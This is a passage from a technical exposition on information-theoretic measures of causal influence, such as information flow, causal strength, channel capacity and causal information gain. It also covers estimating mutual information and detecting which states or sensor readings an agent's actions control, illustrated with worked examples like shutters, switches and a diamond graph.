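where P\*(o) = Σ P(a) P(o|do(a)) is the average probability of the outcome after an intervention. This is the mutual information one would find if a random device chose the actions, as often as the agent usually takes them but without regard to anything else. Ay and Polani compare it with putting dye into a river. The dye is a substance not normally found there, so any that turns up downstream must have come from the place where somebody put it in.

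To calculate the flow, one needs the frequency of each action and the outcome probabilities after each intervention. For the shutters, the agent with the forecast policy opens them on half the days. The room is wet with probability ½ if somebody sets them open and 0 if somebody sets them closed, so

P\*(wet) = ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = ¼,

I(A→D) = H(¼) − (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) ≈ 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits.

This equals I(A;D) under the coin policy, because an agent with that policy is already carrying out the experiment. The chance of rain is ½ after either intervention, so I(A→R) = 0.

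One can also hold a third variable S fixed and ask how much flow remains, written I(A→O|do(S)). Ay and Polani illustrate this with four variables whose graph forms a diamond:

W → X → Z,

W → Y → Z.

W is a fair coin, and X and Y both copy it. Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if not. Since X and Y never differ, Z is always 0.

X and Y are each a fair coin, and either value can be inferred from the other, so I(X;Y) = 1 bit. But if someone sets X, Y still copies W and is 1 half the time whatever the value of X, so the flow from X to Y is 0.

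For W and Z the results are the other way round. Z never varies, so I(W;Z|Y) = 0. Now hold Y at 0:

- setting W to 0 makes X = 0, which matches Y, so Z = 0;
- setting W to 1 makes X = 1, which differs from Y, so Z = 1.

With Y held at 0, W determines Z completely. The same is true with Y held at 1, except that the values of Z are reversed. The flow from W to Z with Y fixed is therefore 1 bit. If Y is not fixed, changing W changes X and Y together and Z stays at 0, so the flow is 0.

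Holding a variable fixed can also reduce the flow. If two independent fair bits travel to a receiver, one directly and the other through a relay, the total flow is 2 bits. Fixing the relay reduces it to 1 bit. The comparison with a river fails when fixing a variable creates flow where there was none, since damming one channel of a river would not do this.

Ay and Polani also use the flow to distinguish two systems with identical records. In both, X and Y copy the same coin. In the first, Z copies X. In the second, Z copies X only when X and Y agree, and is otherwise set by another coin toss. The records are identical because X and Y never disagree unless someone intervenes. With Y fixed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first system and 0.31 bits in the second. The second value is the same as for the shutters because, here too, one setting of X determines Z and the other leaves it to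 chance.

If the flow is positive, a chain of arrows must lead from A to O without passing through the fixed variables. A flow of zero does not rule out influence. The formula still weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so the flow is zero in the town that chlorinates its water every day. It is also zero for the staircase switch, unless the other switch is one of the fixed variables.

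### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues wanted to measure the strength of each arrow in a causal graph, partly so that a researcher could decide which arrows are weak enough to leave out. They proposed five conditions, or postulates:

1. If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph must still fit the observed probabilities without them.
2. If the graph contains only A → O, the strength of the arrow is I(A;O).
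3. The strength of A → O depends only on how O responds to its direct causes and on the joint probabilities of those causes.
4. The strength is at least the conditional mutual information between A and O given O's other direct causes.
5. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set taken from it.

They don't require every reasonable measure to satisfy all five. Information flow fails at least one, and they reject both versions of it as measures of an arrow's strength.

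With nothing held fixed, the flow from the bottom switch to the staircase lamp is zero, while I(A;O|top switch) is 1 bit, which violates the fourth postulate. Deleting the arrow from the bottom switch to the lamp would also leave a graph that does not fit the observed probabilities, because the two would no longer be connected.

The other version has a subtler problem. Its result depends on how the weather and the shutters came to be correlated, a dependence that the third postulate rules out. Under the forecast policy, if somebody holds the weather fixed, the agent always leaves the shutters in the same position, closed if it is raining and open if it is not. The action no longer varies, so the flow to the room is 0. Now suppose the agent watches the clouds that bring the rain. The window and all the observed frequencies are the same, but if somebody forces the weather to be wet or dry,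 the agent still follows the clouds and opens the shutters half the time. The flow is then 1 bit in the rain and 0 otherwise, or 0.5 bits on average.

The objection is valid if the goal is to measure how much the shutters affect the room. Ay and Polani's formula instead measures how much the agent's own variation affects the room once the weather is fixed, and an agent that only copies the weather does not vary under that condition.

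Janzing and colleagues treat an arrow as a wire that carries the value of A to the mechanism for O. Their measure is the effect of cutting that wire and feeding the loose end with random values, which occur as often as A's usual values but have no connection with anything else. The agent goes on acting as before. If S stands for the other direct causes of O, the strength of the arrow is

C(A→O) = Σ P(a,s,o) log₂ [ P(o|a,s) / Σ P(a′) P(o|a′,s) ],

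where the inner sum runs over the random values a′. This is the distance between the probabilities before and after the cut.

Under the forecast policy, every rainy day is a day with closed shutters and a dry room. After the cut, the window behaves as if a coin had set the shutters, and on a rainy day the room stays dry with probability ½. A rainy day therefore contributes log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. On other days the room is dry either way, which contributes log₂(1/1) = 0. Half the days are rainy, so

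C(A→D) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 bits.

The strength is also half a bit under the coin policy. In general, the strength is I(A;O|S) plus a second, nonnegative term that is zero when the action is independent of O's other causes. The half bit comes entirely from I(A;D|R) under the coin policy, and entirely from the second term under the forecast policy, where I(A;D|R) = 0.

In one of Janzing and colleagues' examples, elderly people are more likely to ask for a vaccine, but it is less likely to protect them. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random, whatever their age or wishes. The strength of the arrow measures how much this would change the probability of infection among people of each age, both those who wanted the vaccine and those who did not.

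The calculation requires knowing how O responds even to combinations of causes that never occur, such as open shutters in the rain. Janzing and colleagues also assume that the graph includes every common cause.

Several arrows together can have more strength than the sum of their individual strengths. Suppose a sender transmits three copies of a fair bit and the receiver takes the majority. Each arrow into the receiver has zero strength, because the other two copies still determine the majority when one wire is cut. The three arrows together have a strength of 1 bit. Total strength can also exceed the entropy of the source. If a sender transmits one fair bit to ten separate receivers, the total strength is 10 bits, although the source has an entropy of only 1 bit.

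In the diamond, cutting X → Z replaces one input to the exclusive-or with a coin toss. Z is then 0 only half the time, so the arrow's strength is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The strength of Y → Z is also 1 bit, and so is the strength of the two arrows together. Bastian Steudel found a case in which cutting more arrows has less effect. If W is 0 nine times in ten, each arrow into Z has a strength of 0.47 bits, but the two together have a strength of only 0.29 bits. When both are cut, the two random inputs still agree 82% of the time because each is usually 0.

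The majority vote is the most worrying of these cases for an agent. If two backup systems would do the same job as the agent, the arrow from the agent's action can have zero strength even though the agent and the backups together control the outcome.

### What the action could do

Consider an imaginary city with very few smokers, where smoking always leads to lung cancer. Smoking contributes little to the variation in cancer there, but it has a great deal of power over who gets it. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, use this example to distinguish actual from potential influence. To measure potential influence they propose channel capacity, the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. When the input is an action, this is

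capacity = max over Q of Σ Q(a) Σ P(o|do(a)) log₂ [ P(o|do(a)) / P\*(o) ],

where Q is any set of frequencies for the actions and P\* is now calculated with Q. The agent's actual habits drop out of the formula. Empowerment, a quantity that some researchers use to reward agents, is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later observes.

For the shutters, suppose a random device opens them with probability q. The room is wet with probability q/2, and an average of q bits of uncertainty remains once the position of the shutters is known. The mutual information is

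H(q/2) − q,

which is 0.311 bits at q = 0.5 and reaches its maximum at q = 0.4:

H(0.2) − 0.4 ≈ 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits.

A second way to calculate the capacity shows what the number means. Look for a single prediction about the room that is as close as possible to the truth whichever action somebody takes. The best choice turns out to be a 20% chance of a wet room. Its distance from the true probabilities is

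- shutters closed: 1 · log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits;
- shutters open: ½ log₂(0.5/0.2) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits.

Any other prediction would be further from the truth for one of the two actions. Capacity therefore measures how much the choice of action can change the outcome probabilities.

Gao and colleagues show that capacity has several desirable properties. It is zero exactly when every action gives the same outcome probabilities. It can't increase along a chain of causes, and the combined capacity of independent systems is the sum of their individual capacities. It depends only on the set of outcome probabilities that the actions can produce, so adding an action that has the same effect as an existing one doesn't change it.

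A simpler measure assigns equal frequencies to all actions. Other researchers had used it to study how genes affect one another, because gene states that are rare in one sample can be common under other conditions. For two shutter positions it gives 0.31 bits, almost the same as the capacity of 0.32 bits. But if the agent could close the shutters in nine equivalent ways and open them in only one, equal frequencies would leave them open 10% of the time. The measure would then fall to 0.19 bits, while the capacity would stay the same.

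Capacity is positive as long as the action affects the outcome, even in the town that always chlorinates its water or for the operator who shuts down a plant one day in a thousand. Janzing and colleagues prefer to use the actual frequencies of actions because data on rare actions are sparse, but someone who already knows the mechanism doesn't need those data.

Capacity does not correct for confounding. Gao and colleagues assume there is none, which lets them use P(o|a) in place of P(o|do(a)). The same substitution with records of the forecast policy would give a capacity of 1 bit from the shutters to the rain and 0 from the shutters to the room. Like information flow, capacity is also zero for the staircase switch. When an action can take any numerical value, capacity may be infinite unless one limits the action's size.

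### Whether acting makes the outcome more predictable

Starting instead from mutual information as a reduction in uncertainty leads to a different causal measure. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, examine one that they had introduced the year before:

causal information gain = H(O) − Σ Q(a) H(O|do(a)).

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome while the system runs normally, and the sum is the average uncertainty after an intervention. The experimenter chooses the frequencies Q.

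If O does not respond to A, the gain is zero for every choice of Q. But unlike mutual information it can be negative, and the shutters are an example. Under the forecast policy the room is always dry, so H(D) = 0. If the experimenter sets the shutters by tossing a coin, the average uncertainty is half a bit:

gain = 0 − (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = −0.5 bits.

Taking control away from a competent agent has made the room less predictable. The negative gain still proves influence, because the gain would have been zero without influence. A gain of zero does not by itself prove whether there is influence, since an experimenter who always closed the shutters would also get zero.

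Simoes and colleagues' measure starts from the uncertainty in the undisturbed system, which is 0 bits for the room, whereas information flow starts from the uncertainty after the action has been randomised, which is 0.81 bits. Subtracting the same half bit from each gives −0.5 bits for their measure and 0.31 bits for information flow.

The gain can also be larger for a distant effect than for a nearer one. Suppose a switch is on half the time. When it is on, a panel shows green or blue at random, and when it is off, the panel shows red. A buzzer sounds exactly when the panel is red. The entropy is 1.5 bits for the panel's colour and 1 bit for the buzzer. If somebody keeps the switch on, the colour's entropy falls to 1 bit, a gain of 0.5, and the buzzer's falls to 0, a gain of 1. Simoes and colleagues use a chain with these probabilities to show that no rule like the one for capacity holds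 for causal information gain.

### Counting only what the mechanism uses

Every measure that uses interventions describes a disturbed system. Another approach leaves the system undisturbed and changes the definition of knowing an input.

Suppose a lamp copies switch Y, and switch X happens always to be in the same position as Y. Then I(X;O) = 1 bit and I(Y;O|X) = 0, where O is the lamp's state, so X gets all the credit even though it has no effect on the lamp. The observed probabilities P(o|x) describe a channel from X to the lamp that doesn't exist, a "ghost channel". It disappears if we group the values of X that have the same effect on the lamp for every value of Y, and condition only on the group. Both positions of X fall into the same group, so X now gets 0 bits, and Y gets 1 bit given X's group.

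The total for the two switches is the same as before, because the method only redistributes their mutual information with the outcome among them. It gives the right answer for the rain, since the mechanism that produces rain does not depend on the position of the shutters. It fails for the room under the forecast policy because the room is always dry, so the shutters and the weather together share 0 bits with it.

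Another weakness of the method is that a tiny change in the mechanism can greatly change the answer. If the lamp copied X one time in a million and Y the rest of the time, the mechanism would no longer treat the two positions of X alike, and the share for X would jump from 0 to 1 bit. With three or more inputs, there is also more than one reasonable way to form the groups. For an outcome that is the sum of several numbers, one way reproduces ordinary mutual information, and another gives zero for any set that omits an input.

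### The diamond and the shutters compared

The table gives the results in bits for the diamond and for the shutters under the forecast policy.

| Measure | Diamond, X to Y | Diamond, W to Z given Y | Shutters to rain | Shutters to room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Directed information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping by what the mechanism uses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
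| Channel capacity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Causal strength | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Causal information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the column for W and Z, Y is observed in the first three rows, but it is held fixed by intervention for information flow, capacity and causal information gain. With Y fixed, Z has 1 bit of entropy and setting W removes all of it, so the causal information gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The capacity is also 1 bit, the maximum for a variable with two values. Causal strength applies to arrows, and no arrow runs directly from W to Z, so the figure is for the arrow X → Z.

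The last four measures are nonzero exactly where there is influence. Capacity is the safest of the four for determining whether an action influences an outcome, because it does not depend on how often the agent takes each action. Causal strength suits the question of how much the outcome depends on the connection between the agent's actions and its situation. Under the forecast policy, that connection keeps the room dry. Janzing and colleagues say that the right measure may depend on its purpose.

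But whether the answers are correct depends on the probabilities one puts into the formulas. If there were glass behind the shutters, the last four figures for the room would all be zero, and nobody could learn that from the records of the forecast policy.

### A limit on observational measures

In the shutters example, the observed data lacked a combination because the agent never left the shutters open in the rain. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover prove in *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?* that even when every combination occurs, no formula based on observed data can meet two natural requirements in every case.

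They model a circuit as nodes that send signals to each other in discrete steps. A message M enters at the first step, and they use a measure of information flow to determine which connections carry information about M. A measure is observational if it depends only on the joint probabilities of M and the signals. They first require that whenever a node's output depends on M, the measure must identify an unbroken path of information flow from where M entered to that node.

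The second requirement is that the measure assign flow only to connections that M influences counterfactually, meaning that for some fixed values of all the random elements in the circuit, changing M alone would change the signal on that connection.

The proof uses a circuit with two routes. M is a fair coin, and the first node tosses another fair coin, Z. It sends the exclusive-or of M and Z along the upper route and Z itself along the lower route. A relay on each route passes the signal on, and the last node combines the two signals to recover M:

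first node → (M xor Z) → upper relay → (M xor Z) → last node,

first node → (Z) → lower relay → (Z) → last node.

Neither signal on its own carries any information about M, so ordinary mutual information detects no flow on either route between the first node and the last. A measure that guarantees an unbroken path of flow between those nodes must assign flow to at least one route. But both signals are fair coins, and they differ exactly when M is 1, so swapping them leaves the joint probabilities unchanged. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore conclude that a measure that assigns flow to one route must also assign it to the other. Changing M would not change the signal Z, however, so the measure has assigned flow to a route that M does not influence.

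An observational measure would still fail even if it treated the upper and lower routes differently. In a second circuit, the first node could send Z along the upper route and the exclusive-or along the lower one. The joint probabilities would be the same as in the first circuit, so the measure would give the same answer for both, and that answer would be wrong for at least one of them.

The theorem shows that for some circuits, no observational measure that guarantees a trail works, but it does not show this for most circuits. The proof requires Z to be exactly fair. If Z were 1 in 60% of cases, the exclusive-or would share about 0.03 bits with M while Z shared none, and the two routes could be identified with enough data. A measure that does not guarantee a trail, such as mutual information, can also avoid the problem.

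Even an experiment on M would not separate the routes. Nothing else in the circuit affects M, so setting it gives the same probabilities as observing it. To separate the routes, the experimenter would have to change M while keeping Z the same. Under the probabilistic definition of influence used so far, M influences neither signal taken alone, just as the bottom switch on the staircase does not influence the lamp.

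Counterfactual influence also has a drawback. If the circuit combined M with a coin toss and kept no record of the toss, the result would still count as influenced by M, although no later node could recover anything about M from it. Venkatesh and colleagues accept this drawback where researchers can test counterfactuals directly. Researchers can do this with a simulated neural network by rerunning it with the same random numbers and a different message, but they can't do it with passive recordings of a brain.

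## Estimating mutual information and testing for control

The figures for the shutters and the thermostat came from known probabilities. Anyone studying a real agent must instead estimate the mutual information from a limited number of observations. The estimate can be badly wrong even under the coin policy.

### Too few samples

The simplest method is to count how often each pair of action and outcome occurs and treat those frequencies as the probabilities. This plug-in estimate is too high on average.

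Suppose an agent presses one of ten buttons at random, and a lamp that has no connection with the buttons shows one of ten colours at random. In 100 trials the agent presses each button about ten times, and ten presses will not spread evenly over ten colours. One button might coincide with green three times and never with blue. This unevenness makes the estimated mutual information positive. Because the true value is zero and no estimate can be negative, the errors cannot cancel out over repeated experiments.

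Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives its approximate size. With r actions, s outcomes and N independent samples, the average overestimate is about

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

For the buttons, the formula gives 81/(200 × 0.693) ≈ 0.58 bits. This is only the leading term, and it is too low with so few samples. If all buttons and colours are equally likely, the average estimate is about 0.69 bits.

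With two actions, two outcomes and 100 samples, the bias is 0.007 bits. That hardly matters for the shutters under the coin policy, where the true mutual information is 0.31 bits, but it is as large as the true value for the thermostat. In the trial that prevents pregnancy in both groups, the mutual information between the pill and thrombosis is 0.0004 bits, and the bias exceeds this until the trial has about 1,900 women.

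Bâ corrects for this by subtracting the expected bias. In one example, an insurer compares three age groups of drivers with four levels of claim. The true mutual information is 0.014 bits, and with 100 drivers the plug-in estimate is about 0.043 bits too high. Bâ recommends the correction for up to 200 samples and finds that it makes little difference from 500 on. Those thresholds suit small tables, but with ten actions and ten outcomes, the bias at 500 samples is still 0.12 bits.

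Conditioning makes the upward bias worse because it divides the same samples among more cases. With ten equally common situations, the bias for two actions and two outcomes is about ten times as large, or 0.07 bits at 100 samples. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) calls the bias conservative, which is fair if the aim is to confirm that a dependence is small. It is risky for someone looking for influence, because it can suggest influence where there is none.

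An observer who only wants to know whether the mutual information is zero can use a significance test. If the action and outcome are independent, the plug-in estimate multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. For two actions, two outcomes and 100 samples, an estimate above 0.028 bits is significant at the 5% level. The test needs no bias correction because this distribution already includes the bias. But the approximation is poor when there are as many possible pairs as samples, so for the ten buttons the test would find a dependence far more often than 5% of the time.

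A permutation test avoids the approximation:

1. Calculate the plug-in estimate from the real data.
2. Leave the outcomes in place, shuffle the actions among the trials, and calculate the estimate again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that give an estimate at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

Shuffling the actions across trials removes any real connection between actions and outcomes but keeps the frequency of each, so the shuffled estimates have the same bias as estimates from independent data. To test conditional mutual information, the observer shuffles actions only among trials in the same situation.

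### Why neural estimates level off

Counting does not work when the outcome is a camera image, because no image occurs twice. A common alternative is to train a neural network to give each pair of action and outcome a score, f. For any scores at all,

I(A;O) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln (average of e^f over independent pairs),

where an independent pair combines an action with an outcome drawn separately. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Training adjusts the network to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, works in this way.

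McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain why such estimates cannot be both large and reliable. The difficulty is the average of e^f, because a very rare pair with a high score can dominate it. Take the most favourable sample possible, in which all N real pairs score F and all N independent pairs score 0. The formula then gives F, however large F is. But an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in N samples. If independent pairs score F with that probability, the true average of e^f is at least e^F/N, and the right-hand side is at most

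F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N.

A cautious observer therefore cannot report more than ln N nats from this formula.

A different formula would not remove the limit. McAllester and Stratos consider any method whose estimate, for every distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. With N samples, where N is at least 50, such a method gives at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. This is about 47 bits for a million samples, and certifying that the mutual information is at least 100 bits would take roughly 10¹⁴ samples.

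Their proof compares distributions that cannot be distinguished using a sample of size N. For any distribution with a great many rare values, there is another whose number of values is proportional to N², and a sample of size N from either will probably contain no rare value twice. The two samples then look alike, but the smaller distribution has little entropy and so can carry little mutual information. A method that never overstates the mutual information for the smaller distribution must also give a low estimate for the larger one.

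The paper that introduced MINE claimed to prove that a moderate number of samples is enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof, which applied a standard inequality to f instead of e^f. They suggest estimating H(O) and H(O|A) separately and subtracting the second from the first. The result is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound on the mutual information, but this method did better than the lower bounds in their experiments.

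The limit matters most when comparing large values, such as how well two robots' movements predict what their cameras will show. A few reliable hundredths of a bit are enough for deciding whether an action has any influence. The observer should calculate the bound on data the network has not trained on, since a network can memorise chance pairings. A bound near zero is weak evidence of independence, because a badly trained network also produces one.

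### Series that drift

The tests above assume independent samples, but an agent's successive actions and observations are rarely independent. The statistician Udny Yule asked in 1926 why time series sometimes show nonsensical relations. The philosopher Elliott Sober later used such a relation against Reichenbach's principle. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces Sober's invented figures for eight years:

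| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

*Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (Sober, 2001) argues that any two quantities that rise steadily for unrelated reasons will be correlated, and that attempts to rescue the principle of the common cause, which says that correlated quantities must be causally connected, fail. Sober stipulates that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain do not affect each other and have no common cause. In his data, both are below their averages in the first four years and above them in the last four. If we record only "above" or "below" for each year, the plug-in estimate of their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum.

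Kevin Hoover replies that the table shows an association in a sample, whereas Reichenbach's principle is about probabilities. Frequencies estimate probabilities only if the process stays the same from year to year, and these processes change. Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is real. Two quantities that are independent within each of two periods can be dependent in the pooled data, for example if both are low in the early period and high in the late one. Steel concludes that the counterexample succeeds but that nobody should apply the principle to such data.

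San Pedro notes that the date screens off the correlation. In the later half of the period both quantities are certain to be above average, so knowing one adds nothing about the other. San Pedro finds it hard to see how a date could be a cause, and prefers to say that the correlation is "purely formal" and needs no causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with the existing defences of the principle and reformulates it.

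Hoover's point is useful for testing agents because learning agents change their behaviour over time, so their actions will appear to be related to anything else that changes over the same period. If a robot presses a lever more often as the morning goes on and the room warms up, the presses will seem to be warming the room. A longer record doesn't necessarily help, since both trends may continue.

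Shuffling doesn't solve this problem. Four "above" years can be arranged among eight in 70 ways, and only two of them, a perfect match and a perfect mismatch, give 1 bit. The permutation test therefore gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 3%, and wrongly suggests a connection, because the shuffled series alternate between high and low years far more than either original does.

A time-shift test keeps each series in order and slides one along the other, moving the values that fall off the end to the beginning. In Sober's example, two of the eight possible positions give 1 bit, so the p-value is 25%. The test suits series that wander or oscillate around a stable level. If both series follow a daily cycle, the observer should shift by whole days, because other shifts would put the two cycles out of step and make the real alignment look unusual. The test isn't strictly valid for series with a steady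 trend, because joining the end to the beginning creates a jump.

When data follow a trend, it is often better to compare changes. In Sober's data, the sea level rose by more than its average in one of the seven intervals between years, and the price of bread rose by more than its average in three, including that one. Chance alone would produce this overlap three times in seven.

A relation between drifting series can still be real. *The analysis of nonstationary time series using regression, correlation and cointegration* (Johansen, 2010) applies methods for drifting series to annual mean temperature and sea level, which have an obvious physical connection.

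Randomising the actions gives a more dependable test. If an agent chooses each action by an independent coin toss, its actions have no trend. An observer can generate thousands of new action sequences the same way, pair each with the real outcomes, and count how often the mutual information estimate is at least as high as the one from the real actions. The test works however much the outcomes drift, because if the actions have no effect, the real sequence is just another random draw.

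### Detecting when an agent has control

A robot arm can move a block on a table only when the block is within reach. The causal graph for the whole task needs an arrow from the action to the block's next position, but at most moments that arrow makes no difference. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, try to detect the moments when it does. Their measure, causal action influence, is

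I(S′;A|S=s),

where s is the present state of the arm and everything around it, and S′ is the next position of the block. Ordinary conditional mutual information averages this quantity over all states, which would hide how much the arm's influence changes from one moment to the next.

Seitzer and colleagues say that the agent is in control of the block in state s if the arrow from the action to S′ is active there whenever the agent uses a policy with full support. They prove two propositions:

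- When a policy sets the action, the arrow is active in state s if and only if A and S′ are dependent given S=s.
- If A and S′ are dependent in state s under any one policy, they are dependent under every policy with full support, and the agent is in control. If they are independent under one policy with full support, they are independent under every policy, and the agent is not in control.

The second follows from applying the earlier argument about random actions to a single state. One random policy is therefore enough to test for control, and Seitzer and colleagues use one that makes all actions equally likely.

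The state has to include every common cause of the action and the block's movement, since a hidden one could create a dependence that looks like control. Missing variables can also hide control, as the unseen switch did in the staircase example.

The measure applies to a situation rather than to a particular action. If the arm is next to the block and moves away, the agent still counts as in control, because another movement would have pushed the block.

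No continuous state ever occurs twice, so an observer can't simply count what happened in state s. Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict S′ from the state and the action, as a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. To score a state, they draw K = 64 random actions, obtain the 64 predictions, and calculate

Ĉ(s) = (1/K) Σᵢ D( p(s′|s,aᵢ) ‖ (1/K) Σₖ p(s′|s,aₖ) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average distance between the prediction for one action and the mixture of all 64 predictions. If the arm is out of reach, the predictions are the same and the score is zero. The score also levels off, because it can never exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits, but that is harmless when the only question is whether it is above a threshold.

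They tested the measure on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent on a line slides an object by running into it, and in the other, a robot arm picks up a block. The table compares the measure with three alternatives: how unpredictable the block's next position is, a transformer's attention to the action when predicting the block, and whether the simulator registers contact. AUC is the probability that a random state with control scores higher than a random state without it, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of detections that are correct and recall is the share of real cases detected.

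| Method | Sliding, AUC | Sliding, F1 | Robot arm, AUC | Robot arm, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Unpredictability | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Contact | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Each F1 score is the highest that the method could reach at any threshold. The agent was in control in 45% of the robot-arm test cases, so labeling every case as control would have scored 0.62, the same as attention.

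Seitzer and colleagues approximated the correct answers for the arm. They calculated the region the arm could reach in one step and counted the agent as in control if the block lay inside it. Detection was worse on a harder test set from an arm moving at random, where only 3.3% of cases involved control. In one episode the measure missed several steps in which the arm hovered near the block without touching it. Seitzer and colleagues report that networks sometimes fail to learn how actions affect objects, and this error makes real control look like zero. The method also requires someone to specify in advance which parts of the state belong to which object.

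### Randomising the actions and testing each reading

When the observer can't record every common cause, the alternative is to replace the agent's usual actions. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, do this to find which of an agent's many sensor readings its actions affect. They begin with an example in which mutual information ranks the readings in the wrong order:

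C = a hidden cause with variance 1,

action = C + noise,

controlled reading = β × action + noise,

distractor = C + noise.

All the quantities are normally distributed. Suppose β = 1, the noise in the action and the distractor has a variance of 0.1, and the noise in the controlled reading has a variance of 1. The action then shares ½ log₂ 2.1 ≈ 0.54 bits with the reading it controls and about 1.26 bits with the distractor, which it does not affect. These are the true values, not estimates, so more data or a better estimator would not change which is larger. If a random device sets the action with the same variance, the action still shares 0.54 bits with the controlled reading but none with the distractor.

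Their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, does not estimate mutual information at all. It compares ordinary runs with randomised ones:

1. Run the agent 80 times for 200 steps with a simple probing policy, which moves the joints in waves and responds weakly to the state.
2. Run it another 80 times from the same range of starting positions, choosing every action uniformly at random.
3. For each reading, calculate its average absolute change over 1 step, 5 steps and 10 steps in every run.
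4. Compare the 80 ordinary values with the 80 randomised ones, using a t-test for each of the three intervals. Multiply the smallest of the three p-values by three, to allow for having made three attempts.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the readings, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the readings selected.

Each run contributes one number to each t-test, so the samples are independent even though successive moments within a run are not. A reading that drifts by itself will drift in the same way in both sets of runs.

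Liu and colleagues tested the method in 12 settings built from six simulated control tasks. Each task has between 5 and 24 real readings, to which they added 6, 50 or 100 distractors. Some distractors wandered or oscillated on their own. In the settings with 50 or 100 distractors, others imitated the statistics of real readings or drifted as the episode progressed. The researchers then trained a standard learning algorithm on the selected readings. They gave the methods that used only observation an advantage by supplying the number of readings to select.

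The randomised test had an average F1 of 0.95, and the agents trained on its selections matched agents that received exactly the real readings in 11 of the 12 settings. These are the average scores on five tasks with 50 distractors:

| Task | All readings | Selected by mutual information | Selected by randomised test | Real readings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Cheetah | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
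| Walker | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| Finger | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| Hopper | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Selecting readings does not always help. The walker did best with all its readings, including the distractors. The hopper counts as a match only because it learned almost nothing with any set of readings.

None of these distractors shared a hidden cause with the actions, so a further experiment added a hidden, slowly changing disturbance that could affect the agent's actions, 12 extra distractors, both, or neither. It confounds them only when it affects both. The table gives the F1 for selecting the right readings, averaged over three tasks. The conditional method uses a network to test whether knowing the action improves the prediction of a reading when the current state is already known.

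| What the disturbance affects | Randomised test | Mutual information | Conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Actions only | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Distractors only | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

When the confounding path was open, selection by mutual information included an average of 8.5 of the 12 confounded distractors, while the randomised test included almost none.

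But confounding does not explain the whole fall from 0.92 to 0.40. Nearly two-fifths of it, the drop to 0.72, had already occurred when the disturbance affected only the actions, which opens no confounding path. One possible reason is that a slow disturbance makes the actions drift, so that they resemble unrelated slow distractors. The conditional method scored only 0.50 with no disturbance, so its low score under confounding is weak evidence about conditioning in general. It is also a different estimator from the one Seitzer and colleagues used.

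The randomised test measures how much a reading changes from step to step, so it can miss an action that shifts the reading to a different level without affecting the size of those changes. Liu and colleagues added six readings of this kind to each of three tasks, and the test found almost none of them. When they also compared each reading's average level, they found all six every time, and the overall F1 on the reacher task rose from 0.64 to 0.95. A test that examines readings one at a time would still miss an influence that appears only in a combination of them, like the exclusive-or on the staircase.

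In the experiment with the hidden disturbance, 8.7% of the selected readings were false discoveries, above the target of 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction can exceed its target when the readings are related. A stricter correction, Benjamini–Yekutieli, removed all the false discoveries and lowered recall only from 0.975 to 0.954.

All these results come from simulations in which Liu and colleagues added the distractors themselves, so they knew the right answers. On a physical robot, some readings may respond to actions only indirectly or after a long delay, and 16,000 steps of random movement could damage the robot.

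## Rewarding an agent for mutual information

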